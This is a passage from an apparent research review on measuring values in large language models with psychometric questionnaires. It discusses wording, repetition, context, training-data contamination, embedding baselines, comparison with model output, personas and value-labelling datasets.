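Using only one wording of a questionnaire can produce a difference that disappears under other wordings, or miss one that they would show. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from the Political Compass, a 62-item test that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. With the official wording, changing the language moved GPT-3.5 by 2.125 points on the economic axis. With paraphrased items, the shift was −0.031. But the paraphrased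 items also showed a consistent economic shift between Spanish and English in four of the five models, while the official wording showed it only in Mistral Large.

Paraphrasing an item can change what it measures. For example, changing "It is important to this person to be rich" to "this person enjoys having money" replaces a goal with a taste. *GYROval* cites a study by Nguyen and Ahmad in which restoring the original survey wording lowered the least stable item's noise-to-signal ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. Comparisons with people also depend on the original wording, since that is what people answered. It therefore seems best to give the model both the original and several paraphrases, and to report results for the original separately.

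### Repeating the questions

Models differ greatly in how often they repeat an answer. In one sample described in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people who saw the same personality item twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. A Qwen model did so 54% of the time and a Gemma model 99% of the time, and seven models repeated their answers more often than people did.

Average scores are more stable than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and had a correlation of 0.55. For 35 other items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the correlation between the models' average scores on the two occasions was 0.915. A PVQ value score is based on far fewer items, so it gains much less from averaging.

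If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, more runs add almost no information. JEV, the system in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), scored 0.997 over 30 calls on the intraclass correlation, a measure of repeatability with a maximum of 1. The analysis therefore treats the 12 personas, not the individual calls, as the observations. Counting 30 near-identical answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30), so trivial differences would look significant.

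Testing at temperature 0 also makes answers look more stable than they are. A model that rates an item 5 in 60% of draws and 3 in the rest will give a 5 almost every time at temperature 0, so the tester can't tell that it was close to giving a 3.

Exact repeats add little reliability. In an analysis by Žatuchin that *GYROval* cites, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

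### Changing the conversation beforehand

Discussing chess should not change someone's values. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether this holds for 21 models, most of them from 2023. Each model first exchanged a few messages about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a copy of itself playing a human user. It then answered the 40-item PVQ, with each item sent separately. Kovač and colleagues correlated the model's scores for the ten values after one topic with its scores after another, and averaged the correlations over all pairs of topics.

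Across conversation topics, the value profiles of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct correlated at 0.84 and those of Qwen-72B at 0.73. The chat version of Llama 2 70B reached only 0.47, and the version without chat training 0.17. People's value profiles correlated at 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12, and at 0.59 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues note that this comparison favours the models, since the people had lived through years of change while the models had only switched topic. A model above 0.66 is therefore not necessarily as stable as a person, but one well below 0.59 is clearly unstable. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), from the same group, reported correlations as low as 0.4 between conversation topics and 0.05 between text formats.

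Scores were less stable when models played personas. Kovač and colleagues told the models to play 60 of Tolkien's characters and checked whether characters who valued tradition more than others, for example, still did so after conversations on different topics. The best correlation was 0.43, against 0.57 and 0.66 in the two human studies. For the best model, Mixtral, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43. The order of values within each character stayed steady even as the characters drifted towards one shared profile, so checking only each character's own profile would not have revealed the problem.

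Newer models also seem to vary with context. *GYROval* reports that Trhlik and colleagues (2026) ranked nine models on personality traits and emotions in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. This evidence is less direct because the scores came from free text and did not include values.

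Some changes of context that seem irrelevant can give a model good reason to answer differently. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and found significant differences on three of six cultural dimensions. They count this as instability, but a career coach and a hiring manager may have good reasons to prefer different letters. Chess and grammar are safer contexts for this check because they have less bearing on the answers.

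### Comparing items for the same value

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of agreement among items, can be misleadingly high for models. *GYROval* summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Many psychological questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am careful" and "I am careless". People who agree with one tend to reject the other, and in people the correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. In models they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on questionnaires without reversed items, but around zero or below on those that balanced regular and reversed items.

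The PVQ has no reversed items, so a habit of giving high ratings could alone produce a high alpha for every value. Centring removes much of this effect. A stricter check is to compare items across values after centring. For example, the item about being rich should correlate more strongly with the other power items than with the items about equality. If it does not, the power score is an average of unrelated answers.

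Checking whether a system repeats its answers and checking whether it endorses opposing statements can give opposite results. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* reports that one system, Scout, repeated its answers more often than people did, but also endorsed opposing statements more often.

### Questionnaires in the training data

The PVQ is freely available online and has appeared in thousands of papers, so it is probably in models' training data, which researchers call *contamination*. A model that recognises the test could give the answers it associates with a good profile, just as a job applicant who knows a personality test can choose answers that make them look conscientious.

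Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured contamination in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. They defined two kinds of memorisation. A model has memorised an *item* if it can reproduce the item's content from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, or fill in its most informative word when that word is hidden. It has memorised the *evaluation* if it can identify the value that an item measures and the score that each answer earns. A further test was whether a model could choose the answer that would earn a requested score. The results for the 40-item PVQ were:

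| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the item (similarity, maximum 1) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.41 for a general definition of the value |
| Fill in the hidden word (share correct) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.41 for a model near the bottom of the group |
| Name the value measured (F1) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 for guessing |
| Give the score for each answer (average error) | 0.28 points | 0.00 | 1.94 for guessing |
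| Earn a requested score (average error) | 0.35 points | 0.01 | 2.17 for guessing |

Han and colleagues describe this as strong contamination, but the evidence that models know the exact items is weaker. On average, the reproduced items were less similar to the originals than a general definition of the value was, although ten of the 21 models produced items that were more similar than the definition. GPT-5 seems to have memorised much of the Big Five Inventory, a well-known personality test, but not the PVQ. On a six-point similarity scale, its versions of the items scored 5.74 for the Big Five Inventory and 2.77 for the PVQ.

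The high scores in the other tasks don't require memorisation. Anyone given the list of ten values can see that a portrait of somebody who wants to be rich measures power, and "very much like me" is an obvious way to earn the top score. A model can sometimes guess a hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

Still, the results confirm that most models can identify what the PVQ measures and could produce almost any profile on request. The study does not establish whether they do so without being asked. Paraphrasing the items helps only partly, because it prevents word-for-word recall but a model that can identify what an item measures can also do so from a paraphrase.

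### The value circle in the wording of the items

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, found most of the structure of Schwartz's circle without asking a model to rate anything. Their method, SQuID, uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A model's answers could therefore fall into the circle even if the model doesn't have priorities organised like a person's.

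They produced an embedding for each item of the 57-item PVQ. At first, all the items looked alike, because they all share the same form ("It is important to him to ..."). Opposed values therefore had no negative correlations, and without those there is no circle. Pellert and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average embedding of the whole questionnaire from that of each item:

adjusted embedding of item i = yᵢ − (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₅₇)/57.

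This is the same operation as centring. If we treat each position in the embedding as a respondent, and the numbers in that position as its ratings of the 57 items, the formula subtracts each respondent's average rating.

Pellert and colleagues then combined the items for each of the nineteen values and correlated every pair, which gives 171 correlations. They compared these with those in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. The two sets correlated at 0.74, so the wording accounts for about 55% of the variance in the human correlations. A map of the embeddings formed a rough circle, with the three universalism values side by side and the two power values roughly opposite. After rotation to fit the human map, its two dimensions had similarity coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps still differed in places. For example, stimulation was closer to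 hedonism than it is in people.

The items for each value were also consistent with one another. The best of the five embedding models had an average alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people and −0.05 for random numbers. Humility had the lowest alpha both for people and for the embeddings, where it was 0.46, which suggests that its alpha is low because its items differ in meaning.

The circle may have appeared because the embedding models were trained on text about Schwartz's theory. In their 2026 conference paper, Pellert and colleagues accept that the questionnaire may have been in the training data, but they doubt that this explains the result because they never told the models what they were looking for. This hardly matters for interpreting a model's answers, because whether the circle came from the ordinary meaning of the words or from textbooks about values, it did not come from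 anybody's priorities.

A circle in a chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has priorities of its own, as Rozen and colleagues' value anchor results already suggested. The circle is still a useful minimum requirement, because a model whose answers don't reflect the meaning of the items can hardly be describing itself. The evidence would be stronger if the answers matched the human map much better than the embeddings do, since meaning alone would not explain the difference. Researchers could easily check this by including the embedding map as a baseline.

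The embedding map doesn't show which values people put first, so it cannot explain how a model ranks values. But a model could also have learned the usual human ranking from its training text.

### Comparing models under a fixed prompt

A defender of questionnaires might accept all this but reply that absolute scores don't matter. If every model gets the same items in the same order and answers consistently, the differences between their scores should still be informative, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high can still show which room is warmer.

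*GYROval* offers the best evidence for this reply. It tested twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025), on 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. One set of scenarios measures secular against religious values, and the other measures personal freedom against obedience. The researchers varied the model's role, the topic, the language and the temperature, using eleven of the models for the language and temperature tests. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' rankings stayed similar, with agreement between rankings well above chance for every factor tested.

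However, they kept the order of the two options fixed. In the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify the option that counted towards the score, that option came second in 129. A model that favours second options would therefore score higher in every role, topic and language, and its high rank would look like a stable value. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records do not include its size or the models tested. The researchers plan to repeat part of the study with the options swapped.

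The thermometer comparison works only if the error is the same for every model, but here it often differs. In the stimulation example, the model that tends to choose the first option will seem more adventurous under the high-to-low scale than a model without that tendency, however often the tester repeats the comparison. In *GYROval* itself, some models' scores on the freedom scale were 6.5 times as sensitive to the assigned role as others'.

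The answer format can also create a stable difference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale without a neutral option, and also found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This doesn't prove that the hierarchy was meaningless, since a forced choice can reveal a slight leaning and GPT-4o may simply have learned to give diplomatic answers. But a researcher who used only one format would not have seen that the result depended on it. Like the four-point scale, the PVQ has no neutral option.

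*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly requires that differences between models be large relative to the variation between runs of the same model. For the PVQ, that variation should also include the effects of changing the order, wording and conversation. This standard is hard to meet because the profiles in Huang and colleagues' study differed only slightly.

The most direct test is to calculate the difference between two models separately under each variation. Suppose model A scores +0.8 for benevolence and model B scores +0.5. If reversing the scale lowers both scores by 0.4, the gap is still 0.3 and the comparison holds. If it lowers only A's score, the order flips, and the tester cannot say which model rates benevolence higher. *STONIC* (2026), a study of 35 configurations of open models, applies a similar rule to different kinds of test. It combines scores from questionnaires,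 choices and free responses only if each kind is reliable and the results carry over from one kind to another on the same items. According to *GYROval*, the results did not carry over.

A fixed prompt is more useful for monitoring one model over time. If a developer gives the same questionnaire before and after an update and the profile changes more than it does between variations of the prompt, the update has changed how the model answers. The cause could be a new priority or a new habit of choosing the first option, and the developer would need to reverse the scale to find out which.

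## Checking whether questionnaire scores match what the model writes

A model can pass all these checks and still write in ways that its questionnaire scores do not predict. Testing for this requires realistic texts with a known connection to particular values. Existing value labels are a poor basis for that connection, since few of the older labels that Han and colleagues audited matched the values of the people who agreed with the texts. For *Value Portrait*, they therefore recorded who agreed with each text and what those people valued, instead of asking people which value the text expresses.

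### Linking realistic answers to values

Han and colleagues started with about 1.1 million questions from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and the advice column Dear Abby. After several rounds of filtering, they kept 26 from each of the four sources, 104 in total. One person asks what to do about feeling lonely. Another asks whether he was wrong to make his seven-year-old stepson finish a level of a video game.

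GPT-4o (2024) wrote the answers. Han and colleagues first told it to answer as a person guided by one named value. In a trial of 80 answers, only nine appealed particularly to people who held the intended value. For example, its power-seeking advice to the lonely person was to connect with "influential circles", which reads like a caricature. They then asked for five distinct, polarising answers to each question without naming a value, and about 70% of these appealed more to people who held some value than to other people.

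The final set has 520 answers. Han and colleagues recruited 681 people online, and about 46 of them rated each answer on the PVQ's six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in the 21-item PVQ. For each answer and each value, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings and the raters' scores for that value. They counted a link if the correlation was statistically significant and either above 0.3 or below −0.3. Across the ten values, 549 of the 5,200 possible links met these criteria.

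Many of the links make sense. One answer warned the stepfather that forcing a child to finish games could create negative associations. It appealed to people who valued benevolence (0.32) and put off those who valued achievement (−0.32). When a student asked about a friend who used drugs, the advice to bring in a trusted adult appealed to people who valued conformity (0.53) and not to those who valued self-direction (−0.36).

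### Estimating how many links are accidental

With only 46 raters per answer, some correlations will pass 0.3 by luck. The usual test statistic for a correlation r among n people is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

For r = 0.3 and n = 46, t is about 2.09. If there were no real connection, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 4.3% of the time, giving roughly 220 accidental links among 5,200 pairs. The 549 links are far more than that, but up to two in five of them could be accidental.

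Only positive links count towards a model's score. Song and colleagues found 286 of them, but chance would produce about 110, or 11 for each value. Power has 64, so most of those are probably real. Self-direction has 11, about as many as chance would produce. Some of these may still be real, but a self-direction score based on them deserves little trust.

Some individual links look odd. The answer that advised the lonely person to contact family and old friends appealed to people who valued achievement (0.49) and power (0.37), and put off those who valued benevolence (−0.34). With 46 raters, this could easily be noise.

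Han and colleagues argue that the links between answers and values follow Schwartz's circle. When an answer was linked to two values in the same direction, those values were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle, compared with 3.54 steps when the directions were opposite. But accidental links would show much the same pattern. People who value benevolence tend to value universalism too, so an answer that happens to appeal to people who value one will probably appeal to people who value the other.

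A better test is to find the links with one group of raters and check them with another. Song and colleagues did this with 559 of the original participants and 24,320 ratings. They divided the participants into five groups, found the links using four, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was tested once. Participants in the test groups gave higher ratings to answers linked with the values they prized, a result that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). The links are therefore real on the whole, but they are weak. The partial correlation was 0.06, so a person's values explain well under 1% of the variation in single ratings.

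### Scores of 44 models on realistic answers

In early 2025, Han and colleagues gave 44 models the questions and answers and asked them to rate how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. The models did not write any answers themselves. The researchers used three wordings and presented the rating scale in both directions. They then averaged the ratings of the answers linked to each value and centred the scores.

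Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. The table gives six examples.

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction | Universalism | Tradition | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
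| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Grok 2 (2024) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.56 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The last two models gave almost the same ratings to the answers for every value, so their rankings mean very little. Larger models in the same family generally distinguished more between values. Models that reason step by step before answering scored higher on benevolence than their ordinary versions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.95.

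Han and colleagues report Cronbach's alphas from 0.76 (tradition) to 0.96 (power). The figure for power is less impressive than it looks, because 64 items with an average correlation of only about 0.27 are enough to produce it.

These profiles resemble the PVQ profiles that Huang and colleagues found. The bottom three values are the same, and security replaces universalism in the top three. This is some evidence that models' stated values carry over from abstract portraits to realistic advice. But rating an answer is still a form of self-report, and a model could give a high rating to an answer it would never write.

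### Comparing questionnaire answers with output

Song and colleagues used the same 520 answers to measure what models are likely to write. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a model is to give any answer, even if the model never writes it.

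The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is a tiny number, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Song and colleagues averaged these log-probabilities over the answers linked to a value for each question, and then over questions:

score for value c = mean over questions of [mean of log P(answer | question) over the answers linked to c].

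If a model is more likely to write the answers linked to benevolence than those linked to power, benevolence gets a higher score. The prompt contains only the user's question and an instruction to respond naturally, with no rating scale or mention of values.

Song and colleagues tested eight open models and compared the order of the ten values in the models' output with the order from the PVQ. They also tried a second scoring method, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens.

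| Comparison | Mean rank correlation, whole answer | Mean rank correlation, per token |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ with 21-item PVQ | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 40-item PVQ with output | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| 21-item PVQ with output | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Scores from the two versions of the questionnaire match each other much more closely than either set matches the output. With whole-answer scoring, the correlation between the 40-item PVQ and the output ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B (2025). Benevolence ranked first in the output of seven models and second in that of GPT-OSS 120B (2025), so both methods often show it to be important. Their results differ more for the other values. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the output than on the PVQ, and hedonism ranked lower.

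The second scoring method matters because every extra token lowers the probability of an answer. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the average log-probability was −161.8 for benevolence and −204.9 for hedonism, a gap of 43. If each token lowered the total by 3, hedonism answers that were about 14 tokens longer would produce that gap, whatever the model's priorities. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this penalty, but the result is no longer the probability of giving the answer. Neither method is clearly right, but agreement is low with both, so the main finding holds. The exact figure of 0.3 depends on which method is used.

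### Separating the items from the task

The comparison between the PVQ and the output changes two things at once. The model goes from rating to writing, and the material goes from short portraits to realistic answers. Low agreement could come from either change. Han and colleagues provide the missing case, in which models rate the realistic answers, and three of their models are also in Song and colleagues' study. Ranking the ten values by the published scores gives these correlations:

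| Model | PVQ with ratings of realistic answers | PVQ with output | Ratings of realistic answers with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

For these models, PVQ scores agree no better with ratings of the realistic answers (0.19 on average) than with the output (0.27). Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Gemma 3 4B hardly distinguished between values in its ratings. Still, much of the mismatch seems to come from changing the items. If so, the mismatch is not entirely between what a model states and what it writes, because the model's own ratings also differ between the two sets of items.

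### Recognising what an item measures

Song and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how easily a model can tell what a questionnaire item is about. They showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or personality trait, and asked whether the item measured that value or trait. The average F1 score was 0.69 for the 40-item PVQ but 0.09 for the realistic answers, where always answering yes would have scored about 0.12.

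A model that gives every recognisable benevolence item the rating that suits a helpful assistant will look consistent on the questionnaire even if benevolence has no effect on what it writes. In keeping with this, the value a PVQ item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for randomly assigned values, but it explained no more of the variation in the model's written output than random assignment did.

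The recognition score for realistic answers may be low (0.09) partly because the answers are subtle and partly because many of the links are wrong or unrelated to the answer's content. For example, it is reasonable for a model to label the advice to call old friends as not measuring achievement, but Song and colleagues' scoring counts this as an error.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by rewriting the questionnaire items to be less obvious. For example, they replaced the portrait of a person who follows rules even when nobody is watching with one of a person who waits at a red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m. They also rewrote a 44-item personality questionnaire in this way. If recognition produces the consistency, models should answer the new items less consistently.

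| | PVQ, original | PVQ, rewritten | Personality test, original | Personality test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by models (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Variation explained by the value or trait | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |
| Rank correlation with output | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Consistency fell in all eight models on the personality test (p = 0.004). On the PVQ it fell in only five, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). One reason may be that the rewriting barely disguised the values, since recognition fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. An item about a person who prays before big decisions, for example, is hard to reword without revealing that it is about tradition.

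Rewriting the items also made the questionnaire scores match the model's output somewhat better, which suggests that concrete items are more useful than abstract ones. But nobody has tested the new items on people. A person might wait at a red light out of fear of a fine, so the rewritten item may be a worse measure of conformity, and worse items would also give less consistent answers.

Song and colleagues also compared four models with their *base* versions, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. On the original PVQ, assistant training raised the variation explained by the value from 42% to 61%. On the rewritten items, it was 45% both before and after. We would expect this if assistant training teaches a model to respond to recognisable values, though four pairs of models are too few to reach the usual level of significance.

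The same training made the models describe themselves as kinder. On the questionnaire, their scores for benevolence, universalism and the personality trait of agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. In the text they wrote, the corresponding scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. A developer who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that training had consistently strengthened these values.

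### Giving the model a persona

Researchers who use models to simulate groups of people need personas to change what the model writes as well as how it fills in a questionnaire. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, someone aged 20 to 39 or over 80, someone left-wing or right-wing, and someone with or without a university education. They compared the resulting changes in the ten values with the differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey.

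They compared two sets of changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes have the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item PVQ and −0.03 for the model's output.

| Persona | 40-item PVQ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Woman | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged over 80 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
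| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The questionnaire results are good for age and politics but poor for women and graduates. The personas also exaggerated group differences, changing PVQ scores by more than three times the difference between real groups, relative to the spread of scores in each profile.

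Men and women differ from the average in roughly opposite ways, so the output similarities of −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women suggest that both personas shifted the output in the same direction. The same seems to be true of the left-wing and right-wing personas. Adding a persona may change the style of the answers in much the same way whichever persona is used.

GPT-4o also failed to reproduce group differences when Han and colleagues gave it personas and asked it to rate the realistic answers. It scored 0.58 higher on tradition with a male persona than with a female one, while in the European Social Survey women score 0.11 higher than men. Left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 on hedonism, compared with 0.03 among people. GPT-4o only rated answers here, so the difference between rating and writing cannot explain these errors. Personas seem to work best on items that state the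 value openly, where a model can apply what it learned in training about old people or conservatives.

### Doubts about the output measure

Low agreement between two measures can come from a flaw in either one. Song and colleagues' output scores have several weaknesses. The first is that the models never wrote freely. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the other models might have written quite different ones.

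To check whether the five fixed answers to each question were plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers of its own and ranked all 15 by probability. The best fixed answer had a median rank of 4 overall, but its rank was 1 for both GPT-OSS models and 11 for both Gemma models. At a rank of 11, all ten of the model's own answers were typically more probable than any fixed answer, so the Gemma scores compare answers that those models would rarely give. Even the good ranks may be misleading, because the fixed answers are short and shorter answers tend to have higher total probability.

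Accidental links are another weakness because they add noise to every value score, and all the output results rest on one set of 520 answers. Noise limits how well two measures can agree. The highest correlation to expect is usually the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the PVQ order had a reliability of 0.74 and the output order one of 0.3, even a perfect underlying match would give a correlation of only about √(0.74 × 0.3), or 0.47. The 0.3 is hypothetical, since Song and colleagues do not report the reliability of the output order.

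They do show that the links contain some information about people's values. They found the links using half of the human raters, then applied them to the other half's average ratings. The value linked to an answer explained 8.4% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 2.3% for random links. It explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' output, so this information does not show up in what the models are likely to write.

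This answers the objection that the links are worthless, but not the one that log-probabilities are too crude to reveal a value. Human raters can ignore an answer's length and phrasing, while a log-probability depends heavily on both. A researcher could test this by instructing a model to put tradition first and checking whether the probability of the tradition answers rises. If it did not, the method would be missing even values that the researcher had deliberately introduced.

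Assistant training changed the output profiles of four models in similar ways, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78. This is some evidence that the output scores are more than noise, but a shared change in preferred length or style could produce the same similarity.

### Testing sexism, racism and moral judgement

Jung and colleagues avoided these problems by having models do realistic tasks. They gave three psychological tests to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024), and paired each test with a task in which the attitude the test measures should matter.

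| Test | Task | What counts as the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for male and female candidates | Differences in words associated with gender stereotypes |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to a large American city | Suggesting better-off areas to white users than to Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on moral dilemmas | Advice that favours care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

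In the housing task, the descriptions of the users differed only in race, and the model chose from a fixed list of 20 neighbourhoods in each city. GPT-4o judged whether the moral advice favoured a given concern, for example by telling a user not to oppose a person in authority.

Jung and colleagues also found that the tests were related to one another as they are in people. For example, people who score high on racism tend to score high on sexism. But none of the tests predicted how models behaved in the corresponding task. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that scored lower on these tests tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations.

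The tests and the tasks probably draw on different things a model has learned. Developers train models to reject statements like the sexism test's claim that women seek power by controlling men. A reference letter task contains no such statement to reject, so the model may repeat patterns from letters in its training data, describing one candidate as warm and another as brilliant. This would explain a correlation near zero. The negative correlations are harder to explain and may not replicate, because with 17 models a correlation must be beyond about ±0.48 to be statistically significant, and several of these models belong to the same family.

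These tests measure prejudice and moral concerns, and the pressure to give acceptable answers is probably stronger for racism than for a value such as stimulation. The result may therefore be worse than it would be for most Schwartz values. Agreement between questionnaires is still weak support for any of them, because the racism and sexism tests agreed with each other, as the two versions of the PVQ do, but did not predict what the models did.

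### Evidence that questionnaires predict behaviour

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison for values, between questionnaire scores and choices in dilemmas. The correlation was low but positive, and not much higher in people. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Shen, Clark and Mitra, also examines whether models act in line with their stated values, using actions that reflect particular values. Song and colleagues object that such studies often use actions whose connection to a value nobody has independently checked. The criticism is fair, but independent checking has given only weak support to the links Song and colleagues themselves draw between actions and values, and an action written to express a value may sometimes be the better test.

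Other researchers have reported more favourable results for questionnaires. Jung and colleagues report that Serapio-García and colleagues found a personality test highly reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Nunes and colleagues found reasonable agreement between the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of short moral scenarios for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 (both 2023), although reliability was low. But the scenarios had fixed answer options, so this study again compares one test with another.

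Serapio-García and colleagues' result depends on their sample, which they created by adding varied descriptions of people to the prompt and treating the answers as coming from a population. As with Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, coherent answers under such prompts are evidence that the test can detect differences between personas. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual without a persona, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot, and did not get similarly positive results.

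The two results are compatible, because a questionnaire may reliably show whether a model has understood a description of a person but poorly predict what the model will write without one. Even as a check on understanding, a questionnaire has limits. In Song and colleagues' study, demographic personas changed the PVQ scores in mostly realistic ways but did not change the written output as realistically. An explicit description, such as "a person who puts tradition first", might carry over to the writing better than an age or a political party does. A researcher who simulates older voters should therefore compare the model's written answers with those of real older voters, even if its questionnaire scores match theirs.

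## Labelling values in text with people, dictionaries and classifiers

To compare a model's writing with that of real older people, a researcher has to find out which values each text expresses. The researcher chooses a unit of text, defines the labels, has people label a sample, trains or prompts a classifier to label the rest, and tests the classifier on documents not used to build it.

### Choosing the unit, the definitions and what to record

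Labels can apply to a sentence, an argument, a post or a whole document. Sentence labels show where in a text a value appears, but a single sentence often gives too little context to identify the value. "He refused to sign" could express independence or obedience to a rule against signing, and a reader would need the rest of the paragraph to tell which. Longer passages give more context but usually contain more values, so their labels show less precisely where each value appears.

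One-line definitions are rarely enough, because most mistakes confuse one value with a similar one. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the instructions for a competition between value classifiers, therefore adds rules for telling similar values apart. Help for any group wider than family and friends counts as universalism, not benevolence. A mention of costs or budgets counts as power only if money is an essential part of the sentence and of the reasoning behind a decision. Protecting people counts as universalism if the motive is empathy or justice, and as societal security if the motive is to prevent a danger. A sentence about opening shelters for homeless people could get either label, depending on the reason it gives.

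The researcher also has to decide whether to record only the presence of a value, or its strength and stance as well. A sentence about a hospital closing and one about a hospital opening may both refer to societal security, so a presence label treats them alike. A stance label marks the value as constrained in the first and attained in the second. For *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, a 2024 study of Reddit, annotators recorded strength and stance separately. Three people ranked sentences, three at a time, by how strongly they expressed a value, so they didn't have to agree on what a "4 out of 6" means. Two people then judged whether a sentence was for or against the value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) combines presence and stance in one code, with one number for absence and three for the possible stances.

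### Three datasets and their labels

Most value classifiers learn from one of three public datasets, whose labels have different meanings.

| | ValueNet | ValueEval 2023 | ValueEval 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Everyday situation in one sentence | Argument | Sentence from a news article or party manifesto |
| Size | About 21,000 | 9,324 | 74,231 |
| Labels | 10 values | 54 values, grouped into 20 | 19 values, each attained or constrained |
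| Meaning of a label | The situation bears on the value | The argument appeals to the value | The sentence refers to the value |

*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes ValueNet's situations as more ordinary than those in its own data, and gives the example of whether to say "I miss mom". Such sentences contain few examples of politics or economics for a classifier to learn from.

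Each argument in the 2023 dataset has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance for or against the conclusion. The arguments come from six sources, including religious texts, newspaper editorials and political debates, according to the 2024 version of the dataset's paper. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) describes how the researchers labelled the 4,780 arguments they added to an earlier collection. For each argument, three paid annotators answered 54 yes-or-no questions, one per value, for a total of 774,360 answers. The researchers combined the answers using MACE, a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They then checked 727 arguments by hand, including those where MACE's result was almost evenly split.

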